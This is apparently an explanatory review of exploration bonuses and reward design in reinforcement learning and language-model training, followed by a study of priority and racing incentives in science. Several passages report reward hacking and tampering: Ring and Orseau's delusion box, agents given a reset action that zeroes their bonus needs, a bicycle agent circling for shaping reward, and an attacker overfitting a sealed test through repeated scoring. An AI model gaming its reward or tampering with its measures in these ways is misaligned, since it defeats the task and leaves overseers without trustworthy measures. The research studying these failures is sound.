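For the surprise agents, both modes initially produce one of four equally likely combinations of digit and colour, so each gives 2 bits of surprise on average. After that, each new reading of the active display adds 1 bit because its colour is a fresh coin toss, while the dark display adds none. The count-based bonus has a similar effect because an agent that inspects sees almost the same observation at every step. On a rough calculation, that agent earns at most about 16 over 64 steps, while one that keeps pressing one display button earns about 23.

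If an agent has unlimited time and doesn't discount future rewards, the count-based bonus adds up to infinity whether it inspects or plays, so the bonus gives it no reason to choose either. Total information gain is also the same, at 2 bits, but an agent that plays gets there more slowly, by hearing the alarm or growing steadily surer that it will never ring. Information gain therefore favours inspection only when there is a deadline or earlier knowledge is worth more.

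Playing harms the agent less than the worst case suggests. With the stated probabilities, an agent in play mode that has heard nothing on the first ten alarm steps can be 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. The example proves that several popular bonuses rank the two modes wrongly, but playing would lead to a serious loss only if long delays were likely or the agent had to act on the answer immediately.

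Some measures of learning fail in a second example, which has four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The undiscounted totals are

| Objective | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

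Hellinger and absolute change reward every change in the agent's beliefs, so several small changes can earn more than one large one. The agent responds like a researcher who splits one discovery into five reports because the promotion committee counts reports. Information gain and Brier gain avoid this problem because their undiscounted rewards telescope, so the expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent assigns each a nonzero probability, these two totals reward every genuine improvement in exploration.

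For cases with infinitely many worlds, it is possible to construct a score that always ranks better exploration higher, but no general method can compute it. In tests of simplified versions on 22 small planning problems, one beat Brier gain on 18 and lost on two, although an earlier version had not beaten it at all. These results don't show how the bonuses perform in ordinary training, where an agent may pick up useful evidence before it settles on its final policy.

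### Useful and useless knowledge

A perfect knowledge seeker also values every bit of information equally, which is a weakness. Suppose a hospital robot has time for one action before a patient needs treatment. It can run a test that shows whether the infection is bacterial or viral, or it can read an unfamiliar ten-digit serial number on the bed. The doctor needs the test result to choose a drug, but the test yields at most 1 bit, while the serial number yields about 33 bits and has no bearing on treatment. An agent that maximises information gain therefore reads the serial number. With more time it would do both, so the problem is worst when time is short or a choice is permanent.

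According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), knowledge-seeking agents can concentrate on exploring without having to balance it against exploitation. This is because they never exploit anything. In *AIXIjs*, a dispenser was the only source of reward on the grid. Once the information-seeking agent knew the layout and had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it wandered off at random. The surprise-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser's square because its irregular payouts were the only noise on the grid, so they collected the reward by accident.

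A designer can combine exploration with the pursuit of reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, is an agent that explores for a while when the information it could still gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action that promises the most reward. The threshold falls toward zero, but slowly enough that exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. Under suitable discounting, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero over time in every computable world.

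BayesExp would still read the serial number during its exploration phases, because it seeks information regardless of its use. The long-run guarantee also does little to rule out irreversible mistakes. As *AIXIjs* points out, once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy is equally bad, so the agent counts as optimal by this standard.

Knowledge-seeking agents may be less prone to deceiving themselves than reward-seeking ones. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that a reward seeker would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward, and that a knowledge seeker would not consistently do so. An agent presumably learns little about the world from observations it has written itself. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and that knowledge seekers are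 too specialised to be a general solution for agents that people build to do a job.

### Can automated search find a better bonus?

If people design bonuses badly, a computer might find better ones by trying many and keeping those that help with the task. Metoyer tested whether a bonus found this way would also work on a new task and keep an agent from exploiting a shortcut that was absent during the search.

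The agents moved around small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate bonus responded to four events, namely seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The bonus worked like hunger. Each event had a "need" h that started at 0.5, could grow over time and fell when the event happened. The agent earned the resulting fall in

V = Σ w × h²

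where w is the weight of each need. In the bonus that the search eventually selected, picking something up had a weight of 0.632. The first pickup took that need from 0.5 to zero and paid 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158. The need never grew back, so further pickups in the same episode paid nothing. With all four needs, the agent could earn at most 0.64 from the bonus in an episode, which rules out an endless income like the television's.

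One search used CMA-ES, which concentrates new candidates around earlier successes, and the other drew candidates at random. Each tried 120 bonuses on two training tasks, with three training runs per task. Metoyer retested the three best from each search and kept one. He published the plan, including the final tests, before running any search.

The retest was a useful precaution. All three CMA-ES finalists did worse in it than in the search, as expected if the search had partly selected for luck. But all three random-search finalists did better, so selection for luck can't be the whole explanation.

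The final comparison used 20 new runs for each bonus and task. The numbers are average success rates over the whole of training.

| Reward | Key and door (training task) | Unlock and pick up (training task) | Several rooms (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Plus bonus for new views | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Plus bonus from random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
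| Plus bonus from CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Plus bonus designed by hand | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES bonus did significantly better than the task reward alone, the bonus for new views, and the random-search bonus. On the training tasks, the CMA-ES and random-search bonuses did not differ significantly.

The hand-designed bonus did best on the new task, which all 20 of its agents learned to solve reliably, compared with four for the CMA-ES bonus. It included needs to explore, grasp things and open things, and for this task Metoyer had narrowed the last two to picking up a key and opening the locked door. The CMA-ES bonus rewarded agents for opening the first door or box of any kind, which may have been the wrong one. He didn't test this explanation, and the bonuses also differed in whether the door need returned after being met. Still, the result fits the value-of-information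 argument, since a bonus for events that lead toward the goal should help more than one for events in general.

Metoyer then trained new agents with the CMA-ES bonus on the key-and-door task and gave them a free action that set all four needs to zero. Taking it at the start earned the full 0.64 at once. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the action changes what the bonus measures without changing anything in the world.

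With the extra action, the average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, and only four of 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all 20 without it. Agents with no bonus did better, averaging 0.29, although this comparison used different random seeds and Metoyer had not planned a statistical test of it.

The reset button raised the average bonus only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. An agent could have pressed it and then solved the task, collecting both rewards. But after a reset, picking up the key or opening the door no longer earned a bonus, so agents lost the guidance that had helped the others learn. Late in training, agents with the button pressed it on only 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random among their seven actions. Their behaviour overall stayed close to random, while agents without the button settled on a clear strategy.

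Automated search therefore found a useful bonus that was still vulnerable to tampering. No candidate was tested in an environment with a reset action, so the search could not select for resistance to it. Metoyer recommends searching in environments that include more varied tasks and the shortcuts designers can anticipate. He tested one new task, one learning algorithm and one shortcut, so we don't yet know whether a search that included the reset action would find a bonus that withstands it, or one that also withstands shortcuts nobody anticipated.

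## Exploration rewards tied to lasting learning or solved tasks

A designer can prove beforehand that a certain kind of bonus won't change what the agent should do, rather than look for a good bonus by trial and error. Researchers developed this approach after several bonuses had gone wrong.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, so they gave it a bonus for riding toward the goal. The program circled its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on such failures, quotes their explanation that they had rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but had not punished it for riding away. The program therefore earned a bonus on every lap.

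### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper on which Klassen lectured, worked out how large the charge should be. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), which is a rough score for how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus on top of the task reward:

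bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over three moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. As the number of moves grows, discounting shrinks the first remaining term toward zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

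For example, suppose an agent starts at A and can move to B and then to C. From C it can leave through an exit, which pays 10, or return to A. The discount factor is 0.9 and the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6. The bonuses for one lap are then 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is

2.7 + (0.9 × 2.4) − (0.81 × 6) = 0

The table compares this with the cyclist's kind of bonus, which here gives a reward of 3 for every move toward the exit and no penalty for going back.

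| Bonus | Total for going straight to the exit | Total for circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3 for each move toward the exit | 16.2 | 21.0 |
| Potential-based | 8.1 | 0 |

The first and last rows are identical because A has a potential of zero. If A's potential were 2, both totals in the last row would be 2 lower, and the exit's total would still exceed the other by 8.1.

The exit also has a potential of zero in this calculation, so the agent loses its 6 when it leaves C. Without this final deduction, the agent would have a reason to end up wherever the potential is highest. Metoyer's bonus for meeting needs had no such deduction, so his agents could keep that reward.

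Leaving out γ also weakens the guarantee. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of training environments, the agent earns a reward in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal, and loses the same amount if it moves away. These rewards cancel around a loop if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With discounting, the gains count for slightly more because they come first. In the example, bonuses of 3, 3 and −6 would make a lap worth 0.84, or 0.09 if γ were 0.99. That is too little to make circling better than leaving through the exit, but an agent that hadn't found the exit would have a reason to keep circling.

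A potential-based bonus is useful because it arrives early, with the agent earning 2.7 for its first move toward the exit. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such an agent learns the same way as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. The bonus therefore acts as a hint, and a bad hint can waste the agent's time but doesn't change which policy is best.

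The ideal potential is the reward that the agent can still expect from each situation. The designer usually doesn't know this value but can use a rough estimate instead. Klassen describes a grid on which each attempted move gives a reward of −1 and about 80% of attempts succeed. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives the approximate number of attempts needed, so a square eight steps away gets a potential of −10.

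Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change except rescaling the task reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended their work by describing all the changes that preserve a given task's best policies.

Engineers often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that could change which policy is best. Studies that found faster learning with potential-based rewards mostly used grid worlds or other simple systems.

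### Paying for progress on a sealed test

A potential-based bonus gives the agent no reason to learn anything that doesn't help with its task. If learning is the aim, the designer can use the same cancellation but let the total depend on how much the agent has learned by the end. Information gain already works this way, as Viteri and colleagues showed, but it relies on the agent's own beliefs. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, instead use an outside test that is sealed, meaning the agent can't choose, change or study its questions.

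After each round of training, the agent earns the fall in its average loss on the test:

reward = E(θ before training) − E(θ after training)

Here θ is the agent's model of the world and E is its loss, which is higher when the model gives the right answers a lower probability. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, up to 1.8 and then down to 1.2, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, the overall improvement, and the agent's total reward can't exceed this improvement however long training lasts.

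This also limits what an agent can earn from noise such as the random television. Suppose its model gives a fair coin a 90% chance of landing heads. The model's average loss is 1.20, and the best possible prediction has a loss of 0.69. The agent therefore earns 0.51 for learning that the coin is fair and nothing from further tosses.

A real test has a limited number of questions, so its score is only an estimate. Let Δ be the largest error in that estimate for any model the agent could arrive at. At worst, the test makes the first model look worse by Δ and the last one look better by Δ, so the agent is overpaid by at most 2Δ. Errors in between cancel, so the limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. If the agent can arrive at N different models, the loss lies between 0 and R, and the test has n randomly drawn questions, then with probability 1 − δ

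Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 models, a maximum loss of 4.6 and 512 questions, the agent's reward is too high by at most 0.94 with 95% probability. A test 100 times as long reduces this limit to 0.09. But a large neural network can memorise a short test, and Δ is then too large for the limit to be useful.

Mittal and Gupta broke the conditions of their theorem on purpose to see what would happen:

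| Broken condition | Apparent progress | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|
| The agent earned rewards for gains but paid nothing for losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| The agent's own training data served as the test | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The agent trained directly on the 24 test questions | 2.39 | −1.50 |

In the first case, an agent can earn rewards like the cyclist, by forgetting something and learning it again. In the second, the measured progress was about 40 times too high. The inflation was just as large at the lowest setting of bias in the training data as at a middle one, so it didn't depend on the agent picking data that made its progress look especially large. The agent earned a reward for getting better at whatever it had just practised, whether or not it remembered anything later.

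An agent can also exploit a test it never sees if it learns its score often enough. In another experiment, an attacker tried up to 8,000 changes to a model and learned each score on the same 200 questions. Apparent progress exceeded real progress by an average of 3.24, and by more than the calculated limit of 1.64 in all 20 runs. The theorem still holds, but the attacker had found models on which the test was less accurate than the calculation assumed. Rounding the scores, or reporting a single score at the end, removed the gap. The attack also failed in every run when the test had 3,200 or more questions.

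### A small gain over choosing at random

In the main experiment, a program learned to solve grid puzzles. It could practise on 24 families of puzzles with a rule to learn and eight of pure noise. A bandit algorithm chose what to practise next, and the experimenters varied only the algorithm's reward. Accuracy is the share of active grid cells the program got right on the sealed test, averaged over 20 runs.

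| Reward for choosing what to practise | Accuracy | Practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| None, but someone removed the noise beforehand | 0.391 | 0% |
| Signed progress on the sealed test | 0.387 | 22% |
| None, with random choice | 0.376 | 25% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 0.347 | 18% |
| Plain prediction error | 0.338 | 50% |

Signed progress clearly beat plain prediction error, which led the program to spend half its practice on noise. But signed progress beat random choice by only 1.1 percentage points, partly because removing the noise completely would have added just 1.5 points. It also reduced the practice spent on noise only from 25% to 22%. The bonus for prediction error on learned features avoided noise better but still gave worse results, so avoiding noise isn't enough.

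Signed progress also requires a sealed test large enough to score the program repeatedly, which random choice does not need. On this evidence, the method is more valuable as protection against false progress than as a way to learn faster. Mittal and Gupta accept that their accuracy lead is narrow and warn that the test may leave out things that matter to whoever uses the program. For example, if the test covered only the serial numbers on hospital beds, the agent would be rewarded for learning those.

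### Two kinds of reward in one microscope

Often there is no answer key to build a test from. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, Kalinin (2026) simulated an electron microscope using real measurements of tiny particles. With limited time, a program had to decide when to take an image and when to measure a spectrum. Spectra were slower to interpret, but only they showed how strongly the material responded to the electron beam at a given location.

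The exploitation reward was the increase in the strongest response found so far. These rewards add up to the difference between the last record and the first, so the program gained nothing by measuring the same spot repeatedly. The simulation added no measurement noise, but on a real instrument, a reading inflated by noise could also set a record and earn a reward.

The exploration reward was the fall in the uncertainty of a statistical model that predicted the response from the image. Kalinin measured this uncertainty on a fixed set of 32 images and penalized the program when it rose. Because the model's early estimates of its uncertainty were unreliable, he multiplied each change by N/(N + N₀), where N is the number of spectra measured so far. This weight grows with N, so a rise in uncertainty and an equal fall later do not cancel in the total reward.

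Suppose N₀ is 10. If uncertainty rises by 0.2 when N is 10, the program loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If uncertainty then falls by 0.2 when N is 30, the program gains 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. It ends with a net reward of 0.05, although uncertainty is back where it started. Repeating such swings would add at most 0.10 in total, because the weight never exceeds 1, so this flaw is much less serious than rewarding gains and ignoring losses.

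A bigger problem was that lower uncertainty didn't mean better predictions. For two of the three types of model Kalinin tested, a fall in uncertainty after a measurement was only weakly related to a fall in prediction error. For the third, a neural network, the error tended to rise as the model became more confident. Removing the weights would have made the rewards telescope, but their sum would still have measured the change in confidence rather than in accuracy.

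Kalinin could calculate the true error only because he had the complete set of measurements. During a real experiment, the program could hold back some spectra as a test, but measuring them takes time. Kalinin notes that a program could also overfit a small test it used repeatedly, which is the weakness Mittal and Gupta's attacker exploited.

With one type of model, the program found stronger responses under the exploitation reward but made better predictions across the specimen under the exploration reward. With the neural network, the exploration reward led to better results on both measures. Simple rules for choosing between images and spectra were often competitive with the trained program. All the results come from a single specimen.

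### One policy to explore and another to act

Instead of training a single policy on both the task reward and the bonus, as in the schemes so far, a designer can train two. The exploring policy receives the bonus and collects experience, and the acting policy learns from that experience using only the task reward. If the explorer spends an hour watching a noisy television, it wastes an hour of data, but the acting policy gets no reward for watching, so training doesn't push it to do the same. Lizzeri and colleagues' investor, who studies one project while using another, benefits from a similar separation.

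The acting policy learns from experience collected by the exploring policy, so it may overestimate an action that the explorer never tried. This error won't be corrected until the acting policy chooses actions itself. Schäfer and colleagues tested separate policies in 2021 on two kinds of task with sparse rewards. Their agents reached the same performance with less experience than agents trained on a combined reward, and were less sensitive to the size of the bonus. Training could become unstable when the two policies diverged, and penalising large differences between them helped.

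In 2022, Chen, Hong, Pajarinen and Agrawal kept the bonus in the policy's reward but required the policy to earn as much task reward as one trained without the bonus. Their method trains both policies and gives the task reward more weight if the one with the bonus falls behind. If both earn nothing, the bonus keeps its full influence. This avoids having to choose the size of the bonus in advance, and they reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games. However, if the policy without the bonus is stuck at a low score, the other can meet the requirement with a low score too.

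A novelty bonus doesn't have the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues required, because its size depends on the agent's history as well as its situation. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues extended the proof to cover such bonuses and showed how to convert them into a form that preserves the best policy. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training. It doesn't require training a second policy, but the agent still has to find the best one.

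### One right answer, or one right answer in k attempts

Language models face a similar choice between reliable answers and varied ones. In a common form of training, a model writes several answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program gives each answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. Researchers measure the result with pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

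pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the first chance to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning is much better than the model it started from when each gets one attempt at a problem, but much worse when each gets 64. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The starting models caught up with the trained ones and overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model solved about 9% more of them within 128 attempts than its trained version did. As training went on, the share of problems solved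 in one attempt rose, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that this training mainly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. By contrast, models trained on a stronger model's answers could solve problems they couldn't solve before.

With many attempts, a model may get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. In one school mathematics set, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass many tests.

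Other researchers reached different conclusions. In 2025, Wen and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning and counted an answer only if both it and the reasoning were right. By that measure, trained models did better at every k they tested. In the same year, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the starting model never solved however often it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion in its title, at least for training that presents problems in a planned order. These results can all be right, since Yue and colleagues tested particular training methods on models available in early 2025. Their evidence shows that training for pass@1 can narrow what a model finds, but it doesn't show that such training always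 has this effect.

An example shows why the reward affects the variety of answers. Suppose method X solves 60% of problems and method Y solves the other 40%, and a model can't tell which kind of problem it has. To maximize pass@1, it should always use X, which gives 60%. Its pass@2 is then also 60%, because a second attempt with X fails whenever the first did. To maximize pass@2, it should use X on 60% of attempts and Y on 40%, which raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers pass@1 to 52%.

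Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models directly for pass@k. Their method divides the answers into groups of k and rewards every answer in a group if any of them is right. A wrong answer can therefore share the credit, so the model loses less by trying something unusual. For instance, if two of eight answers are right, 55 of the 70 possible groups of four contain a right answer. Averaging the reward over all possible groups gives each answer its share without drawing groups at random.

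The reward also directs training toward harder problems. When p rises slightly, pass@4 rises 4(1 − p)³ times as much. This factor is 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time but only 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. But if none of the answers is right, every group gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training for pass@1 soon stopped improving pass@1 and barely changed pass@k, while training for pass@k kept improving pass@k without lowering pass@1. A small model trained first for pass@k and then for pass@1 beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much larger models of the time, on a set of logic puzzles. This looks better than the example with X and Y, where variety lowered pass@1, but that example assumes that the model never learns which method a problem needs. If trying both methods teaches the model to tell the problems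 apart, it can improve on both measures.

The best measure to reward depends on how the answers will be used. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 64 programs and keep one that passes, so a high pass@64 is useful. But a nurse who asks for the right dose of a drug needs the first answer to be correct.

### Rewarding exploratory steps in research proposals

A research proposal has no answer key, so its writer can't be rewarded for a correct answer. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write proposals from the titles of funded research projects. Before writing, the model could search the literature, simulate a debate between experts or challenge an assumption, and it could take each step in a conventional or an unusual way.

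In the main version, the model earned a reward only for the finished proposal, which a language model scored for novelty, feasibility and relevance. In a second version, half the reward depended on whether each step along the way opened a new direction and how much it contributed to the proposal. Kargupta and colleagues compared the results with proposals that another language model had reconstructed from the funded projects.

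| | Reward for the proposal only | Reward for the steps too |
|---|---|---|
| Judged more original than the reconstruction | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| Predicted to have more impact on later research | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| Variety of research approaches (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.85 |

When its steps were rewarded, the model challenged assumptions more often. Its proposals became individually more original, but they also became more alike in approach and had lower predicted impact. The same reward did far more harm to a simpler version that couldn't choose how unusual each step should be. That version's success rate fell from 46.6% to 6.5% for originality and from 24.9% to 2.1% for impact, about the same as with no training.

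The judges were language models, which agreed with human annotators on 72% of originality comparisons and 77% of impact comparisons. The differences of four or five points in the main version are therefore weak evidence, but judging errors are much less likely to explain the collapse of the simpler version.

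## What science and patent offices got when they paid for priority and counts

Human researchers are also rewarded for novelty. Under the priority rule, the first scientist to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, even if another publishes it a month later. Universities and governments have added payments for each paper or patent. Some of these schemes covered whole countries for years, so there is plenty of evidence, but it is often hard to tell what would have happened without them.

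### Why credit goes to the first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton explained the priority rule as an exchange. Scientists who publish a result let anyone use it without paying, and in return other scientists acknowledge who found it first. Merton concluded that property rights in science are "whittled down to just this one". Hill and Stein (2025) quote this passage at the start of their study of scientific races, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. If recognition is all that scientists own, they have reason to fight over it, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. In 1961 Merton listed 264 cases in which researchers had made the same discovery independently.

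The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David defended the priority rule in 1994 as a way to reward research that nobody can sell. A university can't easily observe how hard a scientist is working on a problem, but it can see who published first. Because credit comes only with publication, scientists also have a reason to disclose what they know, which lets others build on it.

Another defence is that the rule spreads researchers over different approaches. The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this argument in 2003, following earlier work by Philip Kitcher. Suppose nine laboratories want to solve the same problem. Method X has a 60% chance of being right, method Y has 30%, and there is a 10% chance that neither works. If every laboratory chose the more promising method, nobody would try Y. Under the priority rule, a laboratory also has to consider how many rivals it would face. With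 all nine on X, each has a 6.7% chance of being first, while a laboratory that moved to Y would have a 30% chance. The laboratories stop moving when six use X and three use Y, because each then has a 10% chance.

Strevens also argued that a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so it is reasonable to give the runner-up little reward. But the priority rule offers almost no reward for use. A laboratory that spends a year checking a rival's result, or one that helps hospitals apply it, gets nothing under the rule unless it finds something new along the way.

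### Why racing favours small, quick studies

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer rewarded hasty and careless descriptions. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) modeled this problem with scientists who choose how large a sample to collect before they publish. Larger samples give more reliable results but take longer to collect, which risks letting a rival publish first. In the model, methods that earn more credit become more common, so when being first matters more, sample sizes shrink and results become less reliable.

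A laboratory can benefit from using small samples even when it has no rival. Suppose it has enough patients for one large trial or three small ones, and half of the treatments it might test have a moderate effect while the rest have none. A trial with 64 patients in each of two groups detects a moderate effect about 80% of the time, compared with about 34% for a trial with 20 in each group. In either trial, a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking effective.

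| | One large trial | Three small trials |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results expected | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 6% | 13% |

If credit depends on the number of positive results, three small trials earn more of it. They also find more treatments that really work, 0.51 on average compared with 0.40, so small trials aren't simply bad science. But doctors have less reason to trust any one result, and someone has to do more checking before patients benefit. A race makes small trials even more attractive because each takes less time.

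In *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), an article about this research, Tiokhin says that rewarding priority is understandable and has some benefits, but may tempt scientists to cut corners. In the model, samples grow again if journals treat scooped papers more generously, or if starting a study takes more effort, since a scientist then gains less from running many small ones.

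Rivals can also improve each other's work. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), based on interviews with astronomers, describes competition that motivates them and makes results more robust because competing groups check each other. It also links publication pressure to premature publication, secrecy and "salami slicing" (splitting one piece of research into several thin papers). Whether the benefits or the harms are larger depends on how much scientists lose by coming second and how much they give up to avoid it.

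### What it costs to be scooped

Scientists often abandon a project when a rival publishes first, so the losing project usually leaves no record. Hill and Stein found an exception in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public database, before publishing. The structure then stays hidden for about two to six months, until the paper is ready for publication.

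Upload and release dates show which teams were racing. If two teams upload the same structure before the database releases either one, both finished without seeing the other's answer. The team whose structure is released first wins, and the other is scooped. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, but still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. They were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. This difference in journals accounted for most of the citation gap, which fell to 4% when Hill and Stein adjusted for where the papers appeared. Over the longer term, scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices lost about twice as much as veterans.

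Hill and Stein found that the winners were hard to predict from the teams' experience or the standing of their universities. They also adjusted for the differences they could observe, because losing would look more harmful than it is if better teams won more races. Fame affected how much credit a laboratory got. A well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one got 65% of the citations, while an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one got 46%.

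Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen.

| | In the database | Scientists' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 3% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped project still gets published | 85% | 67% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 21% | 59% |

This mistake can lead scientists to publish too soon. Suppose another month of work would earn a paper 3% more citations, and there is a 10% chance that a rival publishes during that month. A scientist who thinks being beaten would lose her 59% of her citations expects to lose 5.9% by waiting, so she publishes now. If she knew the loss was 21%, she would expect to lose 2.1% and would do the extra work. Better information could therefore reduce some of the hurry without changing the rewards.

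The 21% applies only to teams that had already uploaded their structure. Teams scooped after collecting their data but before uploading had time to change their plans, and coming second led some of them to explain their discovery as well as report it. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after uploading, tended to add more structures to their papers, and wrote more about what the protein does.

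### Hurried work on important proteins

In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model how scientists decide how long to develop a project before publishing. More time improves the result but increases the risk that a rival finishes first. Important projects promise more credit, so more teams try to enter them. The model therefore predicts that scientists will hurry most, and do their worst work, on the most important questions.

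Structural biology is a good place to test this because each structure comes with objective measures of quality that don't depend on whether anyone finds the protein interesting. They include the level of detail in the data, the number of implausible angles in the structure, and its fit to data that the scientists held back while building it, much like Mittal and Gupta's sealed test.

Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure. They based the prediction on facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The prediction explained about 18% of the variation in citation rank. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

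In university and company laboratories, about 10% of the important proteins were in a race, compared with 6% of the unimportant ones. Scientists went from collecting the data to uploading the structure about two and a half months faster for the important proteins, but these structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop that large moves an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

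### Racing or difficulty?

Important proteins may also be harder to solve, in which case their structures would be worse even if nobody raced. Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, since large proteins are usually harder. Size predicted quality well, but adjusting for it reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. They also compared important and unimportant proteins solved under the same senior scientist. A quality gap of about half a standard deviation remained, so careless scientists choosing important proteins doesn't fully explain it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant there.

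Their most informative comparison involves structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to solve many different proteins and make the structures available. These groups publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to race. If structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to solve, the loss of quality should be the same in both kinds of laboratory.

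| Important proteins compared with unimportant ones | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

By this calculation, racing accounts for about 0.4 standard deviations, or 60% of the gap. Hill and Stein consider this estimate cautious because structural-genomics groups may race a little too. But those groups also solved smaller, simpler proteins and had more people working on each structure, which could explain part of the difference.

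A more direct test gives weaker support. Structures that had been in a race were finished about five months faster than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists also respond to rivals they fear but who never turn up, so an observed race is a noisy measure of competition, and noise makes an effect look smaller than it is.

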